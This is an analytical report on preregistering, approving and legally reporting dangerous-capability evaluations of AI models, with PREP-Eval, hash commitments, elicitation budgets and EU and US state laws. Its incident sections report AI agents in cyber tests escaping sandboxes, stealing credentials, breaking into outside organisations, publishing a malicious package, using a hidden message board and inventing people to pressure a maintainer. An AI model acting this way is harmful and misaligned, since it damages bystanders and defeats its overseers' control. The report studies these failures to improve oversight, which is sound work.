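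A developer running a test about nerve agents would have good reason not to publish the threat model or the tasks. Carro and colleagues leave open who should receive and manage registrations, and how to handle trade secrets and information hazards. Anyone who wanted to make PREP-Eval a legal requirement for dangerous-capability evaluations would have to settle both questions.

The protocol allows deviations if the testers can explain them clearly. Pilots take place after the filing, and the testers may revise the analysis once they have explored the data. Suppose two of the ten attempts crash because of a faulty tool. The testers can run them again and record the reason. But they could also discard two successful attacks on the grounds that the simulated network was unusually easy that day, and record that too. The protocol would reveal the second change but not prevent it, so its value depends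 on a reader who knows enough to object.

PREP-Eval also doesn't cover how to turn results into a release decision, which is probably the most useful thing to register for a dangerous-capability evaluation. OpenAI set no score at which GPT-6 Astra would count as "Critical". Without such a threshold, a developer could follow its registered plan exactly and still decide afterwards that the result wasn't worrying. A plan for the network test should include a rule such as "if the model completes the attack even once in ten attempts, we will apply the stronger safeguards".

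### Red-teaming and elicitation

Carro and colleagues argue that registration leaves testers free to explore, as long as they make clear what they planned and what they didn't. They therefore consider the common objection that registration prevents exploration unfounded. People raise this objection because red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, often don't know what they are looking for until they find it.

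One of their examples suggests that both sides have a point. They rewrote a 2023 study by Casper and colleagues as a PREP-Eval plan. The study's team trained a program to write prompts that would make GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, produce false statements. The rewritten plan's target is a falsehood rate above 70%, compared with about 30% for ordinary prompts. The team tried 100 of the program's prompts, and 74 produced false statements.

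The result of 74 out of 100 is above the 70% target, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 82%, so the true rate could easily be below the target. The team also registered nothing publicly, and the plan is reconstructed from the published paper, so no time-stamped record shows whether the team chose 70% before it saw the result. Registering the plan with a stated margin of error would have dealt with both problems.

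However, the same study shows what testers can miss if they look only at a registered metric. When the team trained its classifier on labels from ChatGPT instead of people, the falsehood rate was slightly higher, at 76%. Yet the statements showed no particular tendency to be untrue, and many were toxic or nonsense that resembled computer code. Someone had to read the outputs to see that the method was not better, despite its higher score.

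Testers should leave time for unplanned probing after the planned tests and report it separately. Carro and colleagues accept that PREP-Eval suits neither purely exploratory analyses nor tests on very short timelines, and that established routine tests don't need it. They also consider it less directly applicable to uplift studies, which could follow the methods of psychology and the social sciences instead. These exceptions cover much of the testing developers do in the last weeks before a release. The protocol fits best when someone else has to rely on the result as evidence, as in an audit.

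A more serious objection is that a developer that fixes its prompts, tools and token budget before it knows the model may fail to elicit the model's full capabilities. Claude Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when the AI Security Institute's attempts ended at 100 million tokens. If a plan had capped the budget at 10 million, the result would probably have understated the danger, and the developer could have defended it by pointing out that it had followed the plan.

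It is best for the developer to register a minimum level of elicitation effort. It could commit to a starting token budget, a list of elicitation methods to try, and a rule for when to continue. For example, it might keep doubling the token budget until a doubling adds less than two percentage points to the score. The developer may add methods later but may not drop any, and it reports all of them. Readers can then judge whether it tried hard enough, and the plan gives it no reason to stop early.

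The developer would use the score from the strongest method it found to estimate what the model can do. An attacker would also choose the method that works best, so there is a good reason to pick the strongest method and none to pick the weakest, even if reporting only the top score may look like the selective reporting that registration was supposed to stop. The highest of several noisy scores will still tend to be too high. Testers can avoid this by searching freely on one set of tasks, freezing the winning method, and then scoring it on tasks they haven't used. A plan can therefore leave the search open and set strict rules for the final scoring. The AI Security Institute already separates tasks in this way, and PREP-Eval suggests stating at the outset which tests are for development and which are for the final model.

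### Sealing a plan with a hash

A developer that doesn't want to show its plan to anyone can still prove when the plan existed. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, a change of one comma produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint under a modern hash function. The procedure, known as a hash commitment, has four steps:

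1. The developer writes its plan and adds a long random string to the file.
2. It calculates the fingerprint and sends only that to an independent time-stamping service, which signs it together with the date and time.
3. It runs the evaluation.
4. It gives the file to a regulator or publishes it. The recipient recalculates the fingerprint and checks that it matches the signed one.

The random string prevents a rival from working out the plan by trial and error. Without it, a rival that guessed everything in the plan except the pass mark could calculate the fingerprint for a pass mark of 30%, then 31%, and so on until one matched.

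PRML is a small open-source tool for committing to an evaluation plan before the run. The main description of it comes from its maker's funding appeal on Manifund, a site that funds charitable projects. An evaluator fills in nine fields before the run, and the software calculates a SHA-256 fingerprint and obtains a time stamp from an independent authority. Afterwards anyone can check the receipt offline, and the software returns "PASS", "FAIL" or "TAMPERED". The maker claims only that PRML proves the pass mark was set before the run. He is still seeking $5,000 for an independent security review.

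Sealing a plan doesn't prove that the plan is good or that anyone followed it. A developer could set a very lenient threshold, seal it, and pass. PRML can't yet connect a commitment to evidence from the run itself, which its maker describes as the main remaining technical gap.

The time stamp also doesn't show what the developer did before sealing the plan. A developer could run the test in private, write a plan that fits the result, seal the plan and run the test again. Or it could seal ten plans with ten different pass marks and open only the one that gives the answer it wants, which brings back the problem of the ten runs. A registry could prevent this second trick by numbering each developer's filings and requiring it to open all of them eventually. Enforcing that rule takes an institution with some authority over developers, which cryptography can't replace.

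PRML's creator has changed his own preset criteria for the project. He had set 1 December 2026 as the date by which it must win outside adoption or go into maintenance. He later moved the date to 1 February 2027, widened the definition of success to include a paid contract, and published a correction explaining both changes. The correction is a good example of how to report a deviation, but the case also shows how easily people find good reasons to move a deadline as it approaches.

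He reports a sensible objection from an assurance firm, that its managed assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. A fingerprint adds little if the client trusts the firm that keeps the plan, but it adds more when the developer keeps the plan and the reader has reasons to doubt the developer.

A sealed plan can't reduce duplicated testing. Two developers might each intend to pay virologists to attempt the same tasks for a human baseline. If both seal their plans, each can see only the other's fingerprint, which contains nothing readable. Comparing fingerprints wouldn't help either, because the random strings make them differ even when the plans are identical. The developers would discover the overlap only when they opened the files, after both had paid for the work.

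To keep two developers from duplicating an evaluation, someone must be able to read at least an outline of their plans before the work begins. Developers could publish the topic, the type of test and the expected completion date while keeping the details sealed, or a trusted body could hold both plans and point out the overlap. But even an open plan contains no results. The second developer saves money only if the first finishes in time and shares its results, and a developer with an earlier release date won't wait for them.

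### Registering a test for a future model

In ordinary science, registration works because the data don't exist yet when the researcher files the plan. With an existing AI model, researchers can run any number of unrecorded trials before they file. This lets them p-hack, which means varying an analysis until it produces a statistically significant result. To prevent this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers develop their method on current models, register it along with a list of eligible future models, and then run it on the first eligible model that comes out. Because that model hadn't been released when they registered, they can't have tuned their method to it.

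The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models had to say whether 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 were written by people or by AI. Since the reviews predate public chatbots, the researchers assumed that none were written by AI and counted a result as manipulated if a model labelled at least 3% of them as AI. In the second, models read food diaries for 100 pairs of consecutive days and judged on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. The later day had fewer calories in about half the pairs, so the researchers counted a result as a false effect if a model picked the later day in at least 53% of them.

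The researchers tried 11 configurations, with different prompts, batch sizes and sampling settings, on 20 models from four companies. In the review task they found 23 false effects, and 17 of these (73.9%) disappeared when they used the same configuration on the next model. In the diet task, 32 of 44 false effects (72.7%) disappeared. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 53.5% to 87.5% for the review task and 58.2% to 83.7% for the diet task. Thomas and colleagues then followed their own advice and registered the experiment in March 2026. Seven configurations had produced false effects on the last model before registration, and six of them produced none on the first eligible model after it.

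The diet result needs some care because 53% is a low threshold. The researchers calculated that a conventional significance test would require 59%. Only two of the 44 false effects reached that, and most were small deviations from 50%. About a quarter of all usable results in that task crossed the 53% threshold, whether or not the same configuration had crossed it before. Among the configurations that had, 12 out of 44 (27%) crossed it again on the next model, so choosing a configuration because it gave a false effect was hardly better than choosing one at random. Registration should produce this result, because it removes the benefit of searching but leaves the ordinary error rate unchanged.

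The protocol still blocked at least 60% of false effects when a cheating researcher picked the most promising configuration instead of a random one. When the analysis covered one company's models at a time, it blocked at least 50%, though the samples were very small. The single-company figure is the most relevant to developers, who mostly test successive models of their own.

Neither task involved a dangerous capability. An outside researcher can easily accept the study's average wait of 14.5 days, but a developer deciding whether to release a particular model can't test the next one instead. The developer could adapt the idea by filing its plan before it finishes training the model, though its staff could still practise on intermediate versions.

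If a manipulative prompt often stops working on the next model, a good elicitation prompt may too, so a plan tuned on the old model could also make the new one look weaker than it is. Thomas and colleagues tested whether the next model would still detect real effects by resampling the diet data so that the later day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. The next model detected the effect about as often as the same model did on a second measurement. This is reassuring for research that uses a model to read data, but less so for a hacking test, where the score depends on how well the testers have set up that specific model. A plan filed this early should therefore fix the tasks, the scoring and the decision rule, and set only a minimum for elicitation.

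### Recommendations and actual use

Recommendations to register evaluations have become common. NIST's January 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific pre-registration, according to the appeal on Manifund. The appeal also cites a 48-author paper on frontier AI auditing that recommends registering protocols before results are known. Paskov and colleagues (2025), from the research organisation RAND, treat pre-registration as a gold standard for designing evaluations. Carro and colleagues report a similar proposal for chemical and biological benchmarks, but complain that such recommendations give few details about how to register an evaluation.

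The AI Security Institute says it uses pre-registration in its own work to speed up evaluations while keeping their quality high. Pre-registration could save time, despite the usual worry about extra work, if settling the method early prevents a team from arguing about it later. This is the institute's own description of an internal practice, and outsiders can't compare its plans with its results unless it publishes both.

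There is much less evidence of public registration. *Evaluation Cards* includes a field for a link to a registration, which was empty for all 635 benchmarks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the project gathers what people have published about benchmarks and deliberately leaves commitments made before a run to separate registration systems, which it hopes to link to "once such systems are implemented". A field for whether a benchmark is still maintained, which depends on voluntary disclosure, was also empty for every benchmark. The result shows that public benchmark records don't link to registrations, but not how many developers or institutes register plans privately.

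Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox asks its participants in writing to publish their pass thresholds. PRML's maker read all 29 of its published case studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that a reader could work out the decision rule in only three. Only one gave an explicit number. He has an interest in finding a gap that his product could fill, but he has published his method and his document-by-document record, so others can check the count. If the count is right, the written request achieved very little, even among organisations that had volunteered to take part. His tool hasn't changed this so far. He describes adoption as close to zero, and no paid pilot had closed by the end of August 2026.

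Registration is much more common in research on people than in AI evaluation. Vaccaro notes that the Center for Open Science's general registry holds more than 100,000 public registrations, and that clinical-trial registries are older and larger. She also cites early evidence that registered studies in the social and behavioural sciences report smaller effects and more null results. This would fit with registration reducing selective reporting, but it may also be that more careful researchers are more likely to register.

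She wants conferences, journals and funding agencies to make registration standard for experiments with AI agents. They can do that for academics, who need publications and grants. A company testing an unreleased model needs neither, so a regulator, a government institute or a large customer would have to require registration for most dangerous-capability evaluations.

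## Approving an evaluation before it is run

A developer can register a dangerous test plan as easily as a safe one, but under advance approval an outside body can refuse it.

A reviewer that approves tests before they are run might refuse one because it is redundant or unsafe. To show redundancy, the reviewer has to find an earlier result that can replace the test, and for a new frontier model such a result will rarely exist. Wrongly blocking a useful test may leave a dangerous ability unnoticed, while allowing a redundant one wastes some of the developer's time and money. It therefore makes more sense for the reviewer to point out the earlier result and let the developer decide. The exception is when repeating a test itself does harm, as with the animal tests of chemicals that European regulators can refuse.

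When a test may be unsafe, wrongly approving it is worse than delaying the developer by wrongly refusing it, because the test can hurt people who never agreed to take part. Several incidents in 2026 showed that such harm is possible.

### What went wrong in 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on 898 hacking tasks, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got past both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents took credentials and some private data. The attack didn't raise their scores. Many of them already had the correct answer but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

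A reviewer could have caught part of this. The tests included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. If the reviewer had asked for evidence that every task was solvable, OpenAI would have had to fix or drop many of them. The reviewer could also have asked about monitoring. OpenAI had systems that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though it has since improved its monitoring with hindsight.

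The reviewer could not have found the software flaws, because nobody knew about them. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agents ran. The most useful warning also came too late for any plan written in the spring. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, one of several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the company repaired the affected system and restarted its cyber evaluations, but the people leading the repair didn't know about the message board. Review would have helped most at that point, if OpenAI had been required to list every earlier incident and get permission before restarting.

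OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also building more isolated sandboxes and writing clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve a restart. After the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra, ran the test environments. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several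 hundred rows of a real company's production data. Another model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed.

Only testing the connection would have revealed the main fault, because both companies believed that the environment was sealed and would have said so in the plan. A careful reader of the plan might still have noticed that the prompts put no limits on where a model could search for the hidden information. A few minutes spent looking up the targets' names might also have shown that one fictional target had the same name as a real website.

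At first, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. It later added a fourth incident, from January, to its assessment and concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. In a simulated repeat of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. A reviewer therefore can't count on a model to stop once it sees signs that a target is real.

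The reviewer also cannot count on someone noticing an incident afterwards. The earliest incident in the July report went undetected for about three months, as the Office of Rep. Casar pointed out in a letter to the company.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also got online and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, a contractor the companies shared. Meta confirmed that its evaluator had misconfigured the test, according to EDRM (2026), and CyberScoop quotes Irregular as saying that it had made internet access available "unintentionally". SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one underlying issue in a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic's July report describes a different fictional scenario in each of its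 three incidents.

If the three developers had each filed a plan with a different reviewer, all three reviewers could have approved the same faulty environment. A single inspection of the environment itself could have protected all three developers. Irregular has since fixed the fault and described further work on documenting and revalidating its environments.

Less is public about Google's case. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a commentary by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, mentions a breach by Gemini in May that Google took roughly four months to confirm. The delay suggests a problem with detection or disclosure, but it doesn't show whether a reviewer could have found a fault in the plan.

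In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting real-world harm.

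A reviewer would have had the best chance of catching the problems in this case. Testers had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive real people, and the evaluation ran without live monitoring. A plan could have included all of this. A reviewer would have been less likely to spot the misconfigured prompts that led the agents to treat going beyond the task's scope as the only way to solve it.

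An expert reviewer who shared the institute's habits might have noticed these choices and still approved the plan. Open internet access was common practice, and the institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models but didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. UK AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time. It is also adding finer network controls, live monitoring, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

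Unsanctioned actions occurred in about 8% of the institute's runs, while Anthropic's first review found serious breaches in about one run in 23,500. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the institute also counted less serious actions and many of its cases came from one sustained line of activity. But they suggest that reviewers should concentrate on a few risky environments instead of examining every run.

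### Safety standards since August 2026

Anthropic's response comes closest to an approval procedure. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) sets conditions for every outside organisation that tests the company's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, tests must run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access, and testers must verify this before each evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that the task is solvable, state which targets and actions are allowed, and monitor the run live. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves the agreed scope.

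These conditions would have dealt with most of the faults in the Irregular cases. But here the developer decides whether an outsider may test its model, even though the outsider is supposed to check the developer. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided balance of power between AI companies and their evaluators, who have no uniform rules. A company could use a safety condition to keep out a tester it finds inconvenient, and an outsider would struggle to prove it.

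On 16 October, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published ten voluntary practices for training and testing highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that operators should expect agents to find misconfigurations often and should complete a structured risk assessment before an evaluation starts. Agents should be able to reach only the network addresses on a strict list. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that, before restarting agents after an incident, operators should check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work.

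Under these practices, an evaluation should begin only if the senior leaders of the organisation running it are satisfied with the risk. Approval is therefore internal, and outside auditors have an advisory role. The Mitiga co-founder objects that the document is addressed to organisations that train or test agents, and none of the victims were doing either when they were hit.

OpenAI has introduced a similar internal check. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI also now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

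Almost no standard scores the containment of an individual sandbox, according to TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder. He describes a taxonomy from March 2026 that divides a sandbox into seven layers, including network limits and the handling of passwords, and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4. A scale like this would make reviewers' refusals more consistent, but it would have helped with the Irregular cases only if someone had scored the running environment instead of its description.

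### What ethics boards and biosafety committees can refuse

Uplift studies have human participants, so they may already need approval from an ethics board. The main US regulation, the Common Rule, applies when a federal agency funds or carries out the research. It may not cover a study that a company pays for itself, though the company's university partners often require review anyway.

The board can refuse a study if the risks to participants are unreasonable compared with the expected benefits, or if participants wouldn't give informed consent. It can also object to unnecessary risk, which gives it some power to prevent pointless repetition. But under the Common Rule, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A board could refuse an uplift study that exposed students to a toxic chemical, but it probably couldn't refuse one on the grounds that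 an attacker might later use the findings.

Under the US National Institutes of Health's rules for work with engineered genetic material (the NIH Guidelines), a biosafety committee at each institution checks containment, facilities and staff training, and can refuse an experiment whose containment is too weak. A wet-lab uplift study that uses engineered organisms may need the committee's approval, but a test that only asks a model questions about pathogens doesn't, because it involves no biological material.

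Neither body would have reviewed the 2026 cyber tests, because the plans involved no participants or organisms. The maintainer whom the institute's agent tried to deceive was a real person but not a research subject in any plan. An approval body for AI evaluations would have to protect bystanders, and it would need experts in networks as well as biology.

Both systems still have features worth copying. Under the Common Rule, researchers need the board's agreement to change an approved study, except when the change is necessary to remove an immediate hazard to participants. One experienced board member can approve some low-risk studies, but only the full board can reject a study. The NIH Guidelines require advance approval for some experiments, only a notice at the start for a lower-risk class, and neither for exempt work.

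### What an approval procedure would need

The developer and whoever runs the test environment should submit the application jointly. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, so the form should name one person responsible for the network settings.

The plan itself should cover:

- the question, the exact model version and the safeguards that the testers will switch off;
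- the targets, the permitted actions and every route out of the environment;
- evidence that the tasks are solvable within those limits;
- the results of a recent attempt to escape, and of a check on the live configuration;
- who watches the run, what makes them stop it, and what has already gone wrong in the same environment.

The plan doesn't need to list every prompt, since elicitation has to stay flexible. The reviewer should approve the evaluation's boundaries, and testers can then try new prompts within them without asking permission. They should need permission to add internet access, weaken monitoring or test a more capable model. Approval should also lapse after any escape, so that restarting the evaluation requires a new application.

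Deciding who should review the plans is harder. A developer's own safety board knows the systems but works for a company that wants to release the model. A government institute could see every developer's plans and notice when several use the same faulty environment, but it also runs evaluations, and the British case shows that it can misjudge them. Institutes could review developers' plans and have a foreign counterpart review their own. The counterpart would need the authority to refuse approval, which the international network may not have.

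A reviewer who refuses an evaluation should name the specific danger and the change that would remove it. If the reviewer says only that it is "too risky", the developer can't tell whether to fix the network, the task or the monitoring. The procedure also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if the reviewer misses it. A missed deadline could count as approval for a sealed test, but not for one with live internet access.

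### How much delay is acceptable

Suppose the deadline for review is 30 days. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* describes a US order of June 2026 that sets the same maximum for voluntary government access to models before release. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the median leading model on Epoch AI's capability index held first place for about seven weeks. A 30-day review would take up about three-fifths of a lead that long.

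The test may be much shorter than the review. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators' access before release ranges from less than a week to more than 20 business days. They also warn that longer access could interfere with release schedules. If a worrying first result leads to a second test that needs its own approval, the two reviews take 60 days, which is longer than the median lead.

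This comparison overstates the burden of review in one respect. A model's lead starts only after release, but the developer can file a plan months earlier and have it reviewed during training. The seven-week figure measures competitive pressure, not how long a safe review should take. Testers still can't file early for follow-up tests they didn't foresee, which are often the most important ones.

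The main objection is that the developer can go on training a model while its safety tests wait for a permit. The model becomes more capable, staff may already be using it, and nobody has measured what it can do. Anthropic's pause after the July incidents shows that such a gap in testing can happen. Outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models stopped for "several weeks", Reuters reports, although its internal tests resumed sooner. The company also paused its riskier training environments, which an approval rule that applied only to tests wouldn't require.

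Sorting tests by risk would shorten most of the waits. The periods in this example are illustrative:

| Class of test | Example | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | Written questions about virology | Registration only |
| Tools, in an environment that the reviewer has inspected | Attack on a simulated network | Notice; the reviewer has five working days to object |
| Live internet, real targets or hazardous materials | Hacking test that needs online tools | Approval within 30 days |
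| Emergency | A released model seems to be attacking real systems | Immediate start with normal containment; plan filed within two days |

Developers would have an incentive to describe a test as less risky than it is, and they might also do so by mistake. Irregular's customers, for example, would in good faith have put its tests in the second class. A notice should therefore count only if the reviewer has inspected the environment and the testers check the connection again before each evaluation. The reviewer also needs enough staff to read the notices, or the right to object will have little effect.

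Emergency exemptions carry a similar risk, because every test looks urgent just before a release. A release date shouldn't qualify as an emergency, and an exemption should let developers run a test without the usual wait but still require containment.

A better answer to the objection is to apply the same rule to training. Much of training is now reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards, often with the same tools and sandboxes used in evaluations. OpenAI's agents left their first message in May during a training run, so a rule for evaluations alone would have missed the start of the Hugging Face case. If a hacking test has to wait for approval, similar training should wait too, so that the developer gains nothing by delaying the test.

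Approving evaluations before they are run would require far more review. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month because it was creating environments faster than its systems could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and misconfiguration. Human reviewers still wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings, and faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

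## What developers must report, and to whom

Developers can run most dangerous-capability evaluations without anyone's permission, but the European Union and three US states have passed laws that require them to report some of what they find. The US federal government asks for early access to models but doesn't require it. The most detailed information goes to officials or auditors in confidence, and competitors normally see only public information.

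### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these duties with fines from August 2026.

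The safety and security chapter of the code of practice requires developers that sign it to send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must include all evaluation results that bear on the model's systemic risks. It must also explain what the tasks were, how the testers elicited the model's abilities, how they scored its answers, and how its scores compare with any human baseline. A second tester would need much the same information to decide whether to rely on the results.

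The developer must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can look for mistakes that a description would not show. Five samples may miss even frequent errors. If an automated grader marks 10% of answers wrongly, the chance that at least one of five samples contains such an error is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, compared with about 96% for 30 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should for an important test.

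The model report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can accept it up to 15 business days later if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. Release doesn't depend on the office's approval, so people may already be using the model when officials read the report. The developer may redact only what national security laws require it to withhold.

The public receives much less. The developer publishes a summary if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". The developer can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards.

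A company that hasn't signed the code must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. Officials have to protect the trade secrets in the documents they receive, so the AI Office can't simply forward one company's model report to another. The Act does entitle businesses that build a model into their own products to documentation of its capabilities and limitations. A competitor could be one of those businesses, but the documentation is meant to help it use the model and need not contain the full results of a weapons test.

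### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 share much of their wording. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and place the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

All three laws are about "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in one incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control.

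The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a smaller developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must give the release date, supported languages, intended uses and similar facts, but need not include test results. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. It can put all of this in its system card.

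California requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it sets and assesses its capability thresholds, but doesn't prescribe any particular test. The summaries cover only the assessments the developer makes under its framework, so a developer that has promised few tests has few results to summarise. A developer may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

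The duty to publish starts when the developer releases the model to others. Using the model internally or giving it to an outside evaluator doesn't trigger the duty, so some of the riskiest testing isn't covered. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) points out that most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased research model. For unreleased models, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use.

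The other two laws differ mainly in their deadlines and in what happens to the confidential filings. The New York column below is based on the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the January print of an amendment that rewrote the RAISE Act. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois column is based on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

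| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives confidential filings | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; also the attorney general for incidents |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the office agrees to | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
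| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What the state may pass on | Incident reports, to the legislature, governor, federal government or state agencies | Incident reports and internal-use summaries, to other government bodies | Incident reports, to the same recipients as in California |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But they define critical safety incidents narrowly. The definition covers deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in had no reported deaths or injuries, so it would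 probably have counted only if the agents' behaviour met the test for deception. Other developers learned a lot from OpenAI's published account of that incident, but these laws might not have required even a confidential report.

A developer may redact published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The developer initially decides what is necessary to redact, and an outsider who sees only the redacted version will find that decision hard to dispute.

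The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This could deter selective reporting, but a developer that summarised only its most reassuring run might have a defence, because the prohibition exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Without a registered plan, the state might never learn of the other runs.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a requirement for large developers to run an anonymous internal process for employees to raise concerns, with monthly updates to the employee who raised the concern. California also protects whistleblowers, but New York's law has no such provisions.

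**New York's preparations.** Large developers must register with New York State by 1 January 2027 through a portal that is already open, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports. The registration covers ownership, addresses and contacts, but not test results. State guidance now sets quarterly deadlines for the internal-use summaries, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). On 17 November the attorney general announced a unit to lead enforcement, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

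The state is also setting up a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help review developers' frameworks. But the RAISE Act doesn't require developers to give the centre their full results. Unless they do so voluntarily, the centre may have to repeat some of their work.

From 2028, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's outcome. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law, but the developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the documents on its premises.

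The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to rerun any evaluations. A developer with a weak framework could pass the audit by running the weak tests it had promised. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state is also entitled only to a redacted version, so an auditor paid by the developer may see more than the regulator.

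Illinois also requires machine-readable summaries of the risk assessments. The law does not specify which fields the summaries must contain, so a file with one sentence about low risk would meet the format requirement. If all developers filled in the same fields, anyone could compare their settings and scores automatically.

### Federal requests

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The order is expressly not intended to create mandatory licensing or approval (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

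The order allows the government up to 30 days of access before a model is released to "other trusted partners", a group that gets it early to help protect critical infrastructure. News reports usually describe the 30 days as the period before public release. If the partners receive a model two weeks before everyone else, the government's tests could end two weeks before the launch, giving the developer some time to act on the results. An unsigned draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

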